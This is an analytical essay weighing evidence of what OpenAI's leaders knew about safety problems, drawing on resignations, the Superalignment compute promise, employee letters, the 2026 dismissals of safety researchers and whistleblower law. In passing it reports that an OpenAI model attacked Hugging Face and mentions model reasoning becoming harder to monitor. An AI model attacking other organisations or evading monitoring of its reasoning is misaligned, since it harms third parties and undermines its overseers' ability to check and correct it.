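The later exchange does not confirm what people who left OpenAI had said two years earlier. The two employees were writing about models that did not exist in 2024, and about tests in which a model could act on its own for long enough to attack another company. Executives who declined to add monitoring in 2026 could have judged GPT-4o differently, or its risks could have been small enough that the monitoring they had was justified. Many of the people had also changed. Sutskever and Murati had left, and although Brockman was at the company in both periods, an email he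 might have received in 2026 cannot show what he knew in 2023.

OpenAI's own explanation also separates the periods. "Historically, we have treated misalignment largely as a research question," the company wrote in a post quoted by SiliconANGLE. It said this changed in 2026 because "we've started to see misalignment cause new types of real-world impact". OpenAI has an interest in presenting the danger as new. But it also partly concedes a weakness, because a company that treats misbehavior by its models as a research question may not have people ready to stop it. Still, the statement suggests that in 2023 and 2024 OpenAI had not yet seen the harm, rather than that it had seen it and kept quiet.

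AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a Reuters article, cites five people familiar with the matter who said that staff had raised security concerns even before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. They said that employees took these concerns to top leaders and the board, and that some came away thinking management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security.

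They complained that outsiders, including foreign governments, could steal OpenAI's technology. The company kept most of its code in a single repository, so anyone with access could see many projects unrelated to their job. OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict controls, and that the shared one does not contain the numerical values that determine how its models behave. Its spokeswoman Elana Widmann said the company invests heavily in security and that its recent actions showed its security program was working.

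If the five are right, OpenAI's leaders heard for years that the company's code was poorly protected from spies, and the directors heard it too. That would be important because the outside directors say they were told too little about most other subjects. But a company can protect its code badly and still test well whether its models are safe to release. The account also rests on what unnamed people remembered in 2026. An email warning a director in 2022 or 2023 would be much better evidence, and one may still exist if the employees put their warnings in writing.

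## Statements by safety staff who left OpenAI

The safety staff who resigned from OpenAI in 2024 mostly gave their reasons in public. A farewell post is weaker evidence of what executives had heard than an internal email, but some of these people had run the work they described. Jan Leike, who was OpenAI's head of alignment and led the Superalignment team with Ilya Sutskever, criticized the company in a thread on X on May 17, 2024, as he was leaving.

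### Leike's thread

Goldman and Kahn (2024) report in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* that Leike wrote he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's "core priorities" and that they had finally reached a "breaking point". Emails or meeting notes could confirm whether he argued with executives, but whose priorities were better is a matter of judgment.

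Leike did not name the leaders he meant, but they could hardly have missed a disagreement that lasted so long. Given his rank, he most likely meant the executives who controlled research and its budget, including Murati and Bob McGrew, the vice president of research. A dispute about the whole company's priorities would normally reach the chief executive too, although the thread does not show what Leike told Altman in person.

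Leike's complaint about computing power, or "compute", is easier to check because OpenAI's records would show how much his team had requested and received. According to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024), he wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for some months, that it was sometimes "struggling for compute", and that its research was getting harder to do. Leike also knew more about this than about anything else in the thread, since he ran the team.

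In the best-known line from these statements, Leike wrote that in recent years "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products." He may have meant that staff skipped reviews to meet launch dates, which someone could check, but he gave no examples. As written, the sentence is mostly a judgment about what the company valued more. That judgment doesn't establish whether OpenAI did enough safety work, since a company can put products first and still do enough, or put safety first and do too little because the problem is so hard. Leike's position also gives the statement less weight, because his team was not responsible for current products.

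He was more tentative about the future. He thought OpenAI should spend much more of its effort preparing for the next generations of models, and he was "concerned we aren't on a trajectory to get there". This is a judgment about whether OpenAI was doing enough. He wanted the company to work on security and monitoring, among other subjects, and in 2026 employees warned executives about both. The match shows little, because his list had eight subjects and ended with "related topics", so almost any later failure would have fitted.

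### The promise of 20 percent

When OpenAI announced the Superalignment team on July 5, 2023, it worded its promise of computing power in two ways. At the top of the announcement, it wrote that it was "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Further down, it wrote that it was dedicating the same share "over the next four years to solving the problem of superintelligence alignment". It called the team its "chief basic research bet" but expected many other teams to contribute.

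In the longer version, OpenAI promised the compute to a problem rather than a team, so it could have counted work done elsewhere in the company. It also did not explain how it would spread the compute over the four years. If "compute" meant chips, the natural reading is that OpenAI would use a fifth of the chips it had secured by July 2023 for alignment throughout the period. If it meant a total quantity of computation, OpenAI could have used the 20 percent at any pace. At an even 5 percent a year, the effort would have received a little over 4 percent by the time OpenAI closed the team in May 2024.

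Leike seems to have expected a lot of compute. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) quotes his post from the week of the announcement: "20% of compute is not a small amount". But he and Sutskever were the announcement's named authors, so they share some of the blame for its vagueness.

Four days after Leike's thread, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reported that OpenAI had never kept the promise. About six people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never received anything close to 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. The team's regular budget, which OpenAI revised every quarter, gave it far less. Researchers could request extra "flex" compute between budgets, but the company's leaders routinely turned the team down. The sources said that McGrew delivered the refusals and that Murati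 was among those who took part in the decisions.

One of Kahn's sources said that OpenAI had never set clear measures for the 20 percent, and that nobody told the team whether it would get 20 percent each year, 5 percent each year, or perhaps 1 or 2 percent for three years and most of the compute in the fourth.

These accounts show that OpenAI broke its promise if the promise was about chips, but not if OpenAI meant to spread a fixed quantity over four years. In that case, a team on schedule would also have been far below 20 percent after ten months. Deciding the question requires knowing what share the team received, which Kahn does not report.

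The refusals are better evidence than the percentage. When a team that is well short of its promised share asks for more and is refused, somebody has decided that the chips are more useful elsewhere. McGrew and Murati would therefore have known that the team wanted more compute than it was getting, however they interpreted the promise. That meets the test of a responsible manager knowing a process fact. The evidence of neglect would be stronger if the sources had compared the team with others, since computing power was scarce and OpenAI may have refused many teams.

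Murati's role makes it harder to divide OpenAI's leaders into those who cared about safety and those who did not. She testified that she was the executive who made sure GPT-4 Turbo went through the Deployment Safety Board. She could have firmly believed in reviewing models before release and still thought that a research team working on hypothetical future systems should wait for its chips.

Kahn's sources disagreed about when the team's compute shortage started. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever, the team's leader, voted to dismiss Altman and then stopped working at OpenAI. If they are right, the team may have been punished for his part in the dismissal, or it may only have suffered from losing the one member with enough influence to win arguments over compute. Another source said the shortage had been there from the beginning, which would mean OpenAI was giving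 the team too little while Sutskever was still a director and could have told the rest of the board.

All the sources spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs, their vested equity or both. The team had only about 25 members when it closed, so the sources may have been close colleagues with a shared grievance. Their disagreement over dates suggests they had not agreed on a story in advance. They also acknowledged the team had done some of its research. In December 2023, it published experiments in which a weaker AI model supervised a stronger one, but one source said the lack of compute held back more ambitious ideas.

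OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions, and did not immediately respond to Quartz, which followed up his story. OpenAI had the allocation records and could have published a figure if it had one that helped its case, though its silence is not an admission.

Executives who withheld the compute did not necessarily know that the company's safety work was inadequate. They may have thought that the team could not use 20 percent of the compute well, or that it was better used for testing models close to release. In that case the problem was OpenAI's lack of candor, because the public still had reason to believe that the team would get the 20 percent.

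### The gap OpenAI had already admitted

Leike and Sutskever also made a much larger admission in the announcement: "Currently, we don't have a solution for steering or controlling a potentially superintelligent AI." They added that superintelligence could arrive within the decade. OpenAI published this on its website as its own position and created a team because of it, so even by the strictest standard, the company knew it.

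Critics who say that OpenAI knew in 2023 that it could not control superintelligent AI are right, but the company had said so publicly, whereas the tobacco companies publicly denied what their scientists had found. OpenAI's admission covers only systems that did not yet exist. It does not imply that the company thought GPT-4 or GPT-4o was unsafe.

The admission raises a question about why OpenAI closed the team. In a footnote to the announcement, OpenAI explained that a solution would have to include evidence and arguments that convinced machine learning and safety researchers. It had not announced such a solution by May 2024. According to Axios, OpenAI explained the closure by saying it was redistributing the work across the company. Whether that was a reorganization or a retreat depends on how many people and how much compute the work kept, which OpenAI did not publish.

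### What Altman and Brockman conceded

Altman replied to Leike in a post, saying he appreciated Leike's contributions to alignment research and "safety culture" and was "very sad to see him leave". He wrote, "he's right we have a lot more to do", said OpenAI was committed to doing it, and promised a longer post.

That post, *Sam and Greg's response to OpenAI Safety researcher claims*, followed on Saturday, May 18, signed by Altman and Greg Brockman. They thanked Leike and defended OpenAI's strategy. They wrote that OpenAI had made the world more aware of the risks and opportunities of AGI, and had called for international governance before this was popular. They also said it had laid the foundations for releasing capable systems safely, citing "a great deal of work" on GPT-4 and continuous improvement in how it monitored abuse. Because the future would be harder than the past, they wrote,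 OpenAI had adopted its Preparedness Framework and needed to "keep elevating our safety work to match the stakes of each new model".

Altman and Brockman then wrote that they expected to build products in which AI systems would take actions on behalf of users. They said making these products safe would take "an enormous amount of foundational work". They were "not sure yet when we'll reach our safety bar for releases" and said that delaying releases to meet it would be acceptable. They also wrote that there was "no proven playbook" for the path to AGI.

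The replies are less of a concession than they seem. Leike had said that OpenAI was not on course to solve its safety problems and that it had ranked safety below products. Altman agreed only that much work remained. Nearly everyone in the field believes that, and it would be true even of a company that was doing well. The word "keep" in the longer post implies that safety work had already been rising to match the stakes. Neither reply mentions the 20 percent, the team's requests for chips or its closure.

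Altman and Brockman came closest to admitting inadequacy in their remark about the safety bar, when they accepted that OpenAI could not yet release some planned systems safely. But a company behaves responsibly if it knows its safeguards are not ready and waits until they are. Two years later, executives told worried employees that tests had to proceed quickly so that models could come out on time. This is hard to reconcile with the promise to accept delays, though it does not prove that Altman and Brockman were insincere when they made it.

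Kahn read the longer post as a shift toward testing models under development and away from theoretical work on controlling more powerful ones. The post does emphasize testing, but Altman and Brockman also promised research on "different timescales" and mentioned scalable oversight, the use of AI to help people supervise other AI. Scalable oversight had been one of the Superalignment team's methods.

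Ten days after the post, OpenAI's board created its Safety and Security Committee. According to Fortune (2024), the committee's first task was to spend 90 days evaluating and developing the company's "processes and safeguards", and OpenAI disclosed at the same time that it was training its next frontier model. The directors evidently thought the safeguards needed examination, and they may also have wanted to calm critics, but ordering a review does not show that they had concluded the safeguards were inadequate.

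### Other people's reasons for leaving

If everyone who left had described the same failure, the case that executives knew about it would be stronger. They did not.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance and quit in April 2024, made the statement closest to Leike's. He said he had "gradually lost trust in OpenAI leadership" and in its ability to handle AGI responsibly. He later told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that his doubts had begun before the board dismissed Altman, and that the removal of safety-minded directors afterward "sort of sealed the deal". He thought OpenAI was "fairly close" to AGI and not ready for it. This was a forecast and a judgment about readiness, and he acknowledged that he had not seen what the leaders did behind the scenes. His refusal to sign OpenAI's exit agreement is good evidence that he was sincere.

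Kokotajlo also described a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research about AGI risks, and said the communications and lobbying departments had growing influence over what they could publish. This complaint is easier to check, because drafts and comments from those departments would show whether he was right.

Others said much less about their reasons. William Saunders, another safety researcher, announced on an online forum that he had resigned in February 2024 but gave no reason. Asked why he had posted the announcement, he answered, "No comment." Gretchen Krueger wrote in May that technology companies "in general" can sow division among people who try to hold them accountable, and so disempower them. Goldman thought she was suggesting that OpenAI was doing this. She probably was, given the timing, but she did not describe any incident. She also pointed out that many colleagues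 were still working on policy and ethics, including the Preparedness Framework.

Miles Brundage left in October on friendly terms, writing in his announcement that he was "incredibly grateful" for his time at OpenAI. He expected to have more influence outside the industry, where he could be more independent and publish more freely. He judged that neither OpenAI nor any other laboratory was ready for AGI. He and Kokotajlo both described limits on publishing, but Brundage presented them as a normal drawback of working for a company, while Kokotajlo thought they were getting worse and affecting what the public could learn about risk.

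John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, contradicted Leike almost directly. According to The Decoder, he had been due to take over Leike's position. In August 2024 he left for Anthropic, saying he wanted to concentrate on alignment and return to hands-on technical work. "I'm not leaving due to lack of support for alignment research at OpenAI," he wrote in a message quoted by Fortune (2025). "On the contrary," he wrote, the company's leaders had been "very committed to investing in this area."

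Leike's and Schulman's accounts could both be true. Leike was writing about one team and the months before May, while Schulman was writing in August about alignment research in general, which includes making current models behave as users intend. OpenAI may also have given alignment work more support after the bad publicity. But if Schulman meant that leaders had supported alignment throughout, then two of the people best placed to know disagreed. Schulman may have been warm partly out of politeness, since people seldom criticize an employer in a goodbye note to colleagues.

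Sutskever's farewell is even harder to use as evidence. He led the same team as Leike, left in the same week and wrote that he expected OpenAI to build AGI that would be "both safe and beneficial", as Goldman and Kahn report. Six months earlier, he had urged the directors to dismiss Altman. Kahn's sources said he had played no part in directing the team since then, so he was not reporting on recent conditions there. He also still had a financial interest in the company's success.

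### How many left

In August 2024, Kokotajlo told Goldman that about 30 people had been working on AGI safety and only about 16 remained. "I think it's just people sort of individually giving up," he said.

Kokotajlo's estimate seems to rest on his own knowledge of who worked on what. He had been at OpenAI from 2022 until April 2024 and still had friends doing safety work there. Goldman named ten of the people who had left, including prominent researchers such as Sutskever, Leike and Schulman. But the article has no full list of the original 30, and the total depends on whom Kokotajlo counted. The Superalignment team alone had about 25 members in May, which leaves few of the 30 places for everyone else at the company who worked on long-term risk. Some of the team's members had moved to teams where they could continue similar projects, and counting them differently could change the figure.

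Kokotajlo's estimate also covered only staff working on long-term risk. In May, Goldman had reported that "many dozens" of employees still worked on AI safety of some kind. When Brundage left in October, *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (Meyer, 2024) reported that around half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff had left by August. If that figure came from Kokotajlo, the article omitted the limit to long-term risk that made it accurate.

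OpenAI's spokesperson responded that the company was proud of its record of building "the most capable and safest AI systems" and trusted its scientific approach to risk. The spokesperson agreed that rigorous debate was crucial but did not dispute the number or offer a different one. OpenAI had the personnel records, so its failure to correct the estimate makes the number a little more believable.

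The count is still poor evidence of why people left. Kokotajlo acknowledged that he could not speak for everyone's reasons, although he suspected they were like his. Schulman, one of the ten people Goldman named, had publicly denied leaving for lack of support. OpenAI's executives must have known that many of their AGI safety specialists were leaving, since they had to process the resignations and reassign the work. But they could have learned how many thought the company's safety work was failing only by asking each person or listening to those who volunteered their views.

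### Who leaves and who stays

People who resign are not a random sample of a company's staff. Suppose 20 of 100 safety researchers think the work is dangerously inadequate, and those 20 leave. A reporter who interviews only the people who left will find almost complete agreement that safety is in trouble, while one who interviews only the 80 who stayed will hear that it is going well, so neither will learn that the original group was split 20 to 80.

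Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* reported that most OpenAI employees in 2024 seemed content under the new board and that jobs there were still highly sought after, while a few conscientious objectors left and criticized the company. In Axios's view, the resignations were at least as likely to be the "last gasp of dissent" over OpenAI's strategy of moving fast as the sign of a wider split.

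Contentment among the people who stayed is no better as evidence than the statements of those who left. Those who stayed had salaries and equity to protect, and some may have kept their doubts to themselves. Kokotajlo warned that what counts as a reasonable view inside a company depends on what the majority thinks and on people's incentives. As worried staff leave, the majority becomes more confident without learning anything new about the risks, and the company can become worse at noticing problems.

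Selection distorts the judgments people report much more than the facts they report about process. Whether McGrew refused the Superalignment team's requests for compute does not depend on whether the person reporting it was happy at OpenAI. Discontented people may leave out the requests he granted, but records could correct that. Outsiders could not use records to determine whether the 20 who left had better judgment than the 80 who stayed.

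Salib argues that the resignations are evidence that OpenAI had abandoned its commitment to safety. He calls the company arguably the best place in the world for someone worried about AI risk to work, because it had the leading models, talented colleagues and enormous resources. He thinks people like Leike would give that up only if the company had clearly abandoned that commitment. He considers whether OpenAI's staff sincerely disagreed about the danger, but says that even then it would be irresponsible to close a team ten months after calling its work essential.

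Salib's argument has some force, since Leike gave up a senior post to make his complaint. But it is weaker than it looked when Salib published it on May 22, because Leike and Sutskever stayed in the field. NBC DFW reports that Leike joined Anthropic and that Sutskever was helping to start a new company. A researcher could reasonably move to a competitor for more compute or more congenial colleagues without believing that OpenAI had given up on safety. Salib's conclusion is also hard to reconcile with Leike's appeal to the colleagues he left behind. He told them they could "'ship' the cultural change that's needed", which he is unlikely to have written if he thought the company was beyond repair.

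Joining a competitor also gives a former employee a reason to criticize OpenAI, but it does not reliably predict that they will. Schulman went to the same competitor as Leike and praised OpenAI's leaders.

### The researchers dismissed in 2026

In October 2026, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed the week before, gave a different picture of the company. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to the company's safety oversight bodies, they wrote that until their dismissal staff "could raise safety concerns and disagree openly". They called this part of what had made OpenAI special and feared that the dismissal had frightened their former colleagues into silence.

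OpenAI said it had dismissed three safety researchers for a "breach of trust", after an investigation found that they had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company denied that the decision was about "safety concerns or speaking out" but did not explain what each had done. Balesni believed OpenAI had dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

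The three answered some of the accusations they had heard. They denied leaking information to a news site about new model designs whose reasoning would be harder to monitor. Korbak said OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, a nonprofit evaluator the company had brought in to investigate the attack on Hugging Face, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning monitorable, and said he had removed sensitive details before sharing documents. Wang had already asked the IT department to remove her access to an executive's account when she accidentally opened a sensitive email in it. She said she reported it within minutes.

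Both sides may be partly right. The researchers wrote that OpenAI was developing its policies "in real time" during the Hugging Face investigation, so they could have followed the rules as they understood them while managers sincerely thought they had broken them. OpenAI, however, called the policies "clear". The written rules and the dates on which staff received them would help settle this.

For 2023 and 2024, the letter is useful mainly as evidence against the idea that safety staff at OpenAI could never speak up. Its writers had no reason to flatter a company that had just dismissed them, though describing their conduct as normal did help their case. But they are not good witnesses to the earlier period. Wang is the only one they mention being at OpenAI before 2025, as an intern in 2019, so their statement that openness went back to the company's beginning must rest largely on what others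 told them. That statement is also compatible with Kokotajlo's complaint, because employees may be free to argue in meetings and still have trouble publishing.

If open disagreement was as normal in 2024 as the three say, OpenAI's leaders have less excuse for not knowing what their safety staff thought. Leike's account also suggests that they knew his views, since he described a long argument with them rather than trouble reaching them. They could have understood him and still thought he was wrong.

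## Letters signed by groups of employees

Jan Leike spoke for himself when he resigned, so OpenAI's leaders could treat his complaint as one manager's opinion. A group letter is harder to dismiss, and publishing it shows that management had heard the message by that date. But the signers agree only on the text, and their reasons for signing can be very different.

### The right-to-warn letter

On June 4, 2024, less than three weeks after Leike's thread, thirteen people published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees. Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler, all former employees, signed by name. Two other former employees and four current employees signed anonymously. The other two signers were Ramana Kumar, who had worked at Google DeepMind, and Neel Nanda, who still worked there.

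They asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

- Companies would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, or punish such criticism by withholding money a person has already earned.
- They would provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former employees to raise concerns about risks with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organization.
- They would support a culture of open criticism, in which employees could also take these concerns to the public if they protected trade secrets.
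- They would not retaliate against employees who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

The signers qualified the last request. Once an adequate anonymous process existed, they accepted that people should try it first.

The signers did not ask for changes to the safety work itself, such as longer tests, more computing power for alignment research or a delay to any model. An executive who read the letter would have learned that some employees were afraid to raise concerns, but not what those concerns were.

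The four current employees were also a tiny share of OpenAI's staff, which Sherwood News puts at about 1,700 that September. All four signed anonymously, so outsiders cannot tell whether they worked on safety. Their anonymity suggests that they feared retaliation, and the same fear may have kept others from signing.

### The claim about non-public information

The letter's most important factual claim is that AI companies "possess substantial non-public information" about what their systems can do, how likely various harms are, and "the adequacy of their protective measures". OpenAI would have information about the adequacy of its safeguards whether its tests showed that they worked or that they failed, so this claim does not amount to an accusation that the companies knew their measures were inadequate.

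OpenAI almost certainly had such information, because the Preparedness Framework it had adopted six months earlier required staff to rate models both with and without safeguards. However, the claim does not include those ratings.

The signers had a good reason to be vague. They wrote that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns "except to the very companies that may be failing to address these issues". Someone bound by such an agreement can't publish a bad test result, so the lack of examples doesn't show whether any existed. The signers also wrote only that companies "may" be failing, which falls short of an accusation, and they were referring to AI companies in general.

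The second request, for an anonymous route to the board, is more informative about who at OpenAI knew what. Employees would have had little reason to ask for one if they trusted the existing routes. Helen Toner had complained a week earlier that the directors received inaccurate information about safety processes. If she and the signers were both right, the board could have missed bad news about safety because executives did not pass it on and employees were afraid to. But some employees did take security concerns to the board, according to people who spoke to Reuters.

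### What ordinary whistleblower law left out

The signers argued that ordinary whistleblower protections were insufficient "because they focus on illegal activity", while many of the risks they worried about were not yet regulated. In 2024 no general American law required a company to review a chatbot's safety before releasing it. An OpenAI employee could have told a regulator, for example, that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India before the Deployment Safety Board reviewed it. That would have been a report of a breach of the companies' own rules, but perhaps not of the law. The employee would have had a stronger claim to protection if OpenAI had also told investors that it reviewed every model, because a false statement to investors can be fraud.

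A researcher who thought the reviews were too weak would have had even less protection, because she would have been reporting her own judgment, and no statute set a standard for the reviews.

In its reply, OpenAI pointed to an anonymous integrity hotline for employees and to the Safety and Security Committee, which its board had formed the week before. The hotline met part of the second request, but the company ran it and it did not give employees a protected route to regulators or an independent organization, and Altman sat on the committee. OpenAI also did not say in its reply what its non-public information showed.

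### The letter that brought Altman back

Far more employees had signed a letter in November 2023, when the directors dismissed Altman. More than 700 of about 770 threatened to resign and follow him to Microsoft, according to iFeng's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Bloomberg report. They demanded that the directors resign and reinstate Altman and Greg Brockman. Counts differ, partly because employees kept signing. Sherwood News used a list of 702 signers, while *OpenAI 2024-2025* (2026), a personal blog post, gives 745.

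Nine in ten employees supported Altman at the risk of their jobs, which suggests that most didn't think him dishonest or careless about safety. But several signers later gave reasons that had little to do with trusting him, which weakens the letter as evidence against the directors' complaint.

Rosie Campbell, who worked on AGI Readiness, told the jury in the Musk case that she signed because she feared OpenAI's employees would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety. She understood at the time that Altman's return was "the best way for OpenAI to not disintegrate". She still worried, Local News Matters reports, that the new directors lacked the safety experience of those they replaced.

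Mira Murati gave a similar explanation. According to Khaleej Times, she testified that OpenAI "was at catastrophic risk of falling apart" and that she was concerned about it "completely blowing up". At a Bloomberg conference in June 2026, she said the company would probably have disintegrated if she had not acted quickly to bring Altman back. iFeng contrasts this with testimony from Toner, who thought Murati had been watching which way the wind was blowing without realizing that she was the wind. Toner's account makes Murati look less decisive but does not suggest that she had come to trust Altman.

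Ortutay and O'Brien report that Ilya Sutskever also signed the letter to save the company. He had written the memo about Altman's honesty, using screenshots mostly from Murati. Sutskever and Murati were among the people who knew the case against Altman best, and both supported his return without withdrawing their accounts of his conduct.

Most other signers had not seen the memo, and they complained in the letter that the directors had given no written evidence for their allegations. They may have heard more from Altman's side than from the directors. Tasha McCauley testified that she and other directors received reports of Altman and Brockman calling employees to say, "There's been an evil coup." Her account is secondhand, but no one disputes that the directors stayed silent. Employees also had equity that could have lost most of its value if their colleagues left for Microsoft.

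The signatures are therefore weak evidence about whether Altman had misled the board. They also show little about how staff rated the company's safety work, since an employee who thought it inadequate could still prefer OpenAI to Microsoft.

Sherwood News reports that only 41 of the 702 signers, about 6 percent, had left by September 2024, based on an analysis of public career data, which can miss recent departures. Kokotajlo estimated that nearly half of the people working on AGI safety had left by then. The staff as a whole could easily have been satisfied while that small group was alarmed. Employees who stayed were not always satisfied, either. Campbell was still at OpenAI in September 2024 and left a few months later, after learning that the company was dissolving her team.

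### The 2025 court filing

Campbell was also one of twelve former employees who in April 2025 asked the judge in Musk's lawsuit for permission to file an amicus brief, a submission to the court from people who are not parties to the case. Fortune reports that the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig filed the request for them and that the brief accused OpenAI of abandoning its nonprofit roots and betraying its mission. The headline of Sina's *OpenAI前员工怒批奥尔特曼满口谎言！12人要求追随马斯克参与诉讼* (2026), a repost of an April 2025 news report, overstates their role by saying they wanted to follow Musk into the lawsuit. People who file an amicus brief do not become plaintiffs and need not share a plaintiff's aims.

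Campbell had signed the letter calling for Altman's return less than 18 months earlier. Her two signatures are consistent if she signed the first letter to keep OpenAI from breaking up and the second to keep the nonprofit in control of it.

Hilton, Kokotajlo, Saunders and Wainwright had all signed the right-to-warn letter before joining the brief. Gretchen Krueger, who had announced her departure in May 2024, also joined the brief. Treating the letter, the brief and the individual resignations as the work of separate groups of critics would count several people two or three times.

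OpenAI's lawyers must have known about the filing, so it is good evidence that management had heard the complaint by April 2025. The complaint was mainly about who should control the company. At the time, OpenAI was planning a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's control of the business. It dropped that part of the plan in May 2025, after discussions with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, so the former employees were at most partly responsible for the change. In their main complaint, they did not identify a safety problem that executives had known about in 2023 or 2024.

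### Pacing the Frontier

In late July 2026, hundreds of current OpenAI employees signed a petition on the speed of AI development. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) asks the U.S. government to support international work on the technology and rules that would let the world control how fast automated AI development proceeds. Its signers warned of a real risk that AI capabilities would grow "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems", and wrote that competition pressed every company and country not to slow down alone. The Decoder notes that the petition calls for the ability to slow down if necessary, not for a pause.

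Korbak and colleagues report 394 signers from OpenAI. Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces a count from the first evening, when 350 people from OpenAI had signed, or 3.3 percent of the 10,473 employees listed on LinkedIn. The share at Anthropic was 9.8 percent. By early August the petition had 1,324 signatures across all companies, including Sutskever's, according to Willison.

The OpenAI signers included chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, chief research officer Mark Chen and head of safety Saachi Jain. OpenAI also endorsed the petition, writing that "at some point in the future" AI might accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it. Altman said the company had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Because managers had helped write the petition, it was not a warning from staff to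 reluctant managers.

OpenAI publicly adopted the view that progress might have to slow. This is unusually strong evidence of what the company accepted, and it meets even the strictest test of what a company believes. But the view is about future systems and the lack of means for governments and companies to coordinate, so OpenAI could hold it while thinking that its own safeguards were good. Its earlier admission that nobody could yet control superintelligent AI had a similar scope.

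Management's approval also made signing safer. All four of the then-current OpenAI employees who signed in 2024 did so anonymously. In *Pacing the Frontier*, akrolsmir (2026), an online user who saved the petition's list on its first day, counted 267 anonymous signers out of 1,134 across all companies, so more than three-quarters gave their names. The petition did not criticize the signers' employers, so this does not show that employees had become less afraid to do so.

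OpenAI's signers disagreed about how urgent the problem was. Dean Ball, its head of strategic futures, did not know whether slowing down would ever be necessary but thought it negligent to have no plan. Leo Gao, a member of the technical staff, thought companies and countries had to coordinate a slowdown to survive. Micah Carroll, who worked on preparing for misaligned models, worried that efforts to reduce the risks "may fail to keep up with the pace of development". Vie McCoy came closest to judging the company's past work, writing that recent events had shown "we need to dedicate more resources than we thought to alignment".

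McCoy wrote this days after the public learned that an OpenAI model had attacked Hugging Face. The words "than we thought" imply that some people at OpenAI had underestimated the need, rather than known about it and done nothing. This is one employee's comment, but it fits the company's statement that it had long treated misalignment mainly as a research question.

People with such different views could sign the petition together because its wording was ambiguous. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a longtime critic of the AI laboratories, complained that "address emerging risks" could mean either fixing today's security failures or preventing AI from replacing humanity. Zvi supported the petition but agreed that the ambiguity was deliberate. Leike and John Schulman both signed, although they had disagreed publicly in 2024 about whether OpenAI supported alignment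 research. Their signatures do not show which of them was right.

### Which requests became law or policy

The first request in the right-to-warn letter concerned non-disparagement terms, which OpenAI had already begun to drop when the letter appeared. In a policy on raising concerns published in October 2024, OpenAI described an anonymous reporting line and told employees they could report to government agencies. The policy is the company's own promise, so an employee who thinks OpenAI has broken it needs some other legal ground to sue.

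California enacted part of what the letter called for in SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025 and which took effect in January 2026. The act protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the state attorney general, federal authorities or responsible people inside the company if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The act limits that term to dangers such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage.

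These employees can also report violations of the act itself. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, so an employee who learns that her company skipped a review promised in its framework may now have a violation of law to report, without having to show that the model was dangerous. A researcher who only thinks the reviews are too weak still has to connect that judgment to a possible catastrophe.

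SB 53 also requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting process and to share the reports with their officers and directors at least quarterly. This covers much of the second request and would make it harder for a future board to say it hadn't been told about a problem. The act does not protect employees who give confidential information to the press or the public, so the fourth request has not become law in California.

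The 2026 petition was addressed to the federal government. In September 2026, the lead sponsors of three state laws on frontier AI called on the laboratories to coordinate the pace of development themselves rather than wait for federal action, in a letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026).

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with sponsors from both parties. It would address the gap the 2024 signers described by protecting people who report a substantial and specific danger from AI even if no law has been broken. The bill apparently had not become law by the fall of 2026. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that at the end of October, after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, twenty House Democrats asked Altman to protect the company's whistleblowers.

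## OpenAI's exit agreements and their effect on what was said

The right-to-warn letter's first request concerned non-disparagement terms. Less than three weeks earlier, on May 17, 2024, Kelsey Piper of Vox had revealed that departing OpenAI employees could lose equity they had already earned unless they promised never to criticize the company. On May 22 she published leaked contracts and emails, some signed by OpenAI's top executives. The contracts also affect how to read the other evidence from 2023 and 2024, because a former employee's silence means less if speaking could have cost them a fortune.

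### From resignation to signature

OpenAI paid its employees partly in units, which entitled them to a share of future profits. OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), the contract for the holding company behind these units, set a standard schedule under which a quarter of a grant vested after one year and the rest vested monthly over the next three. Employees generally assume that vested equity is theirs, like salary already paid, and at OpenAI it could be worth millions of dollars.

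The 2024 version of OpenAI's letter to resigning employees gave anyone with vested units 60 days to sign a release of claims or lose the units (OpenAI, 2024). Under the holding company's contract, if a former employee missed the deadline, the units were "cancelled and reduced to zero", and the employee had to return any payments that depended on them.

The holding company's contract allowed OpenAI to insist on a release of claims whose "form and substance" it found acceptable. A release of claims is normally a promise not to sue, and a new employee who read the contract closely could have expected to sign nothing more than that. The General Release that OpenAI sent to departing employees also contained several promises about what they could say.

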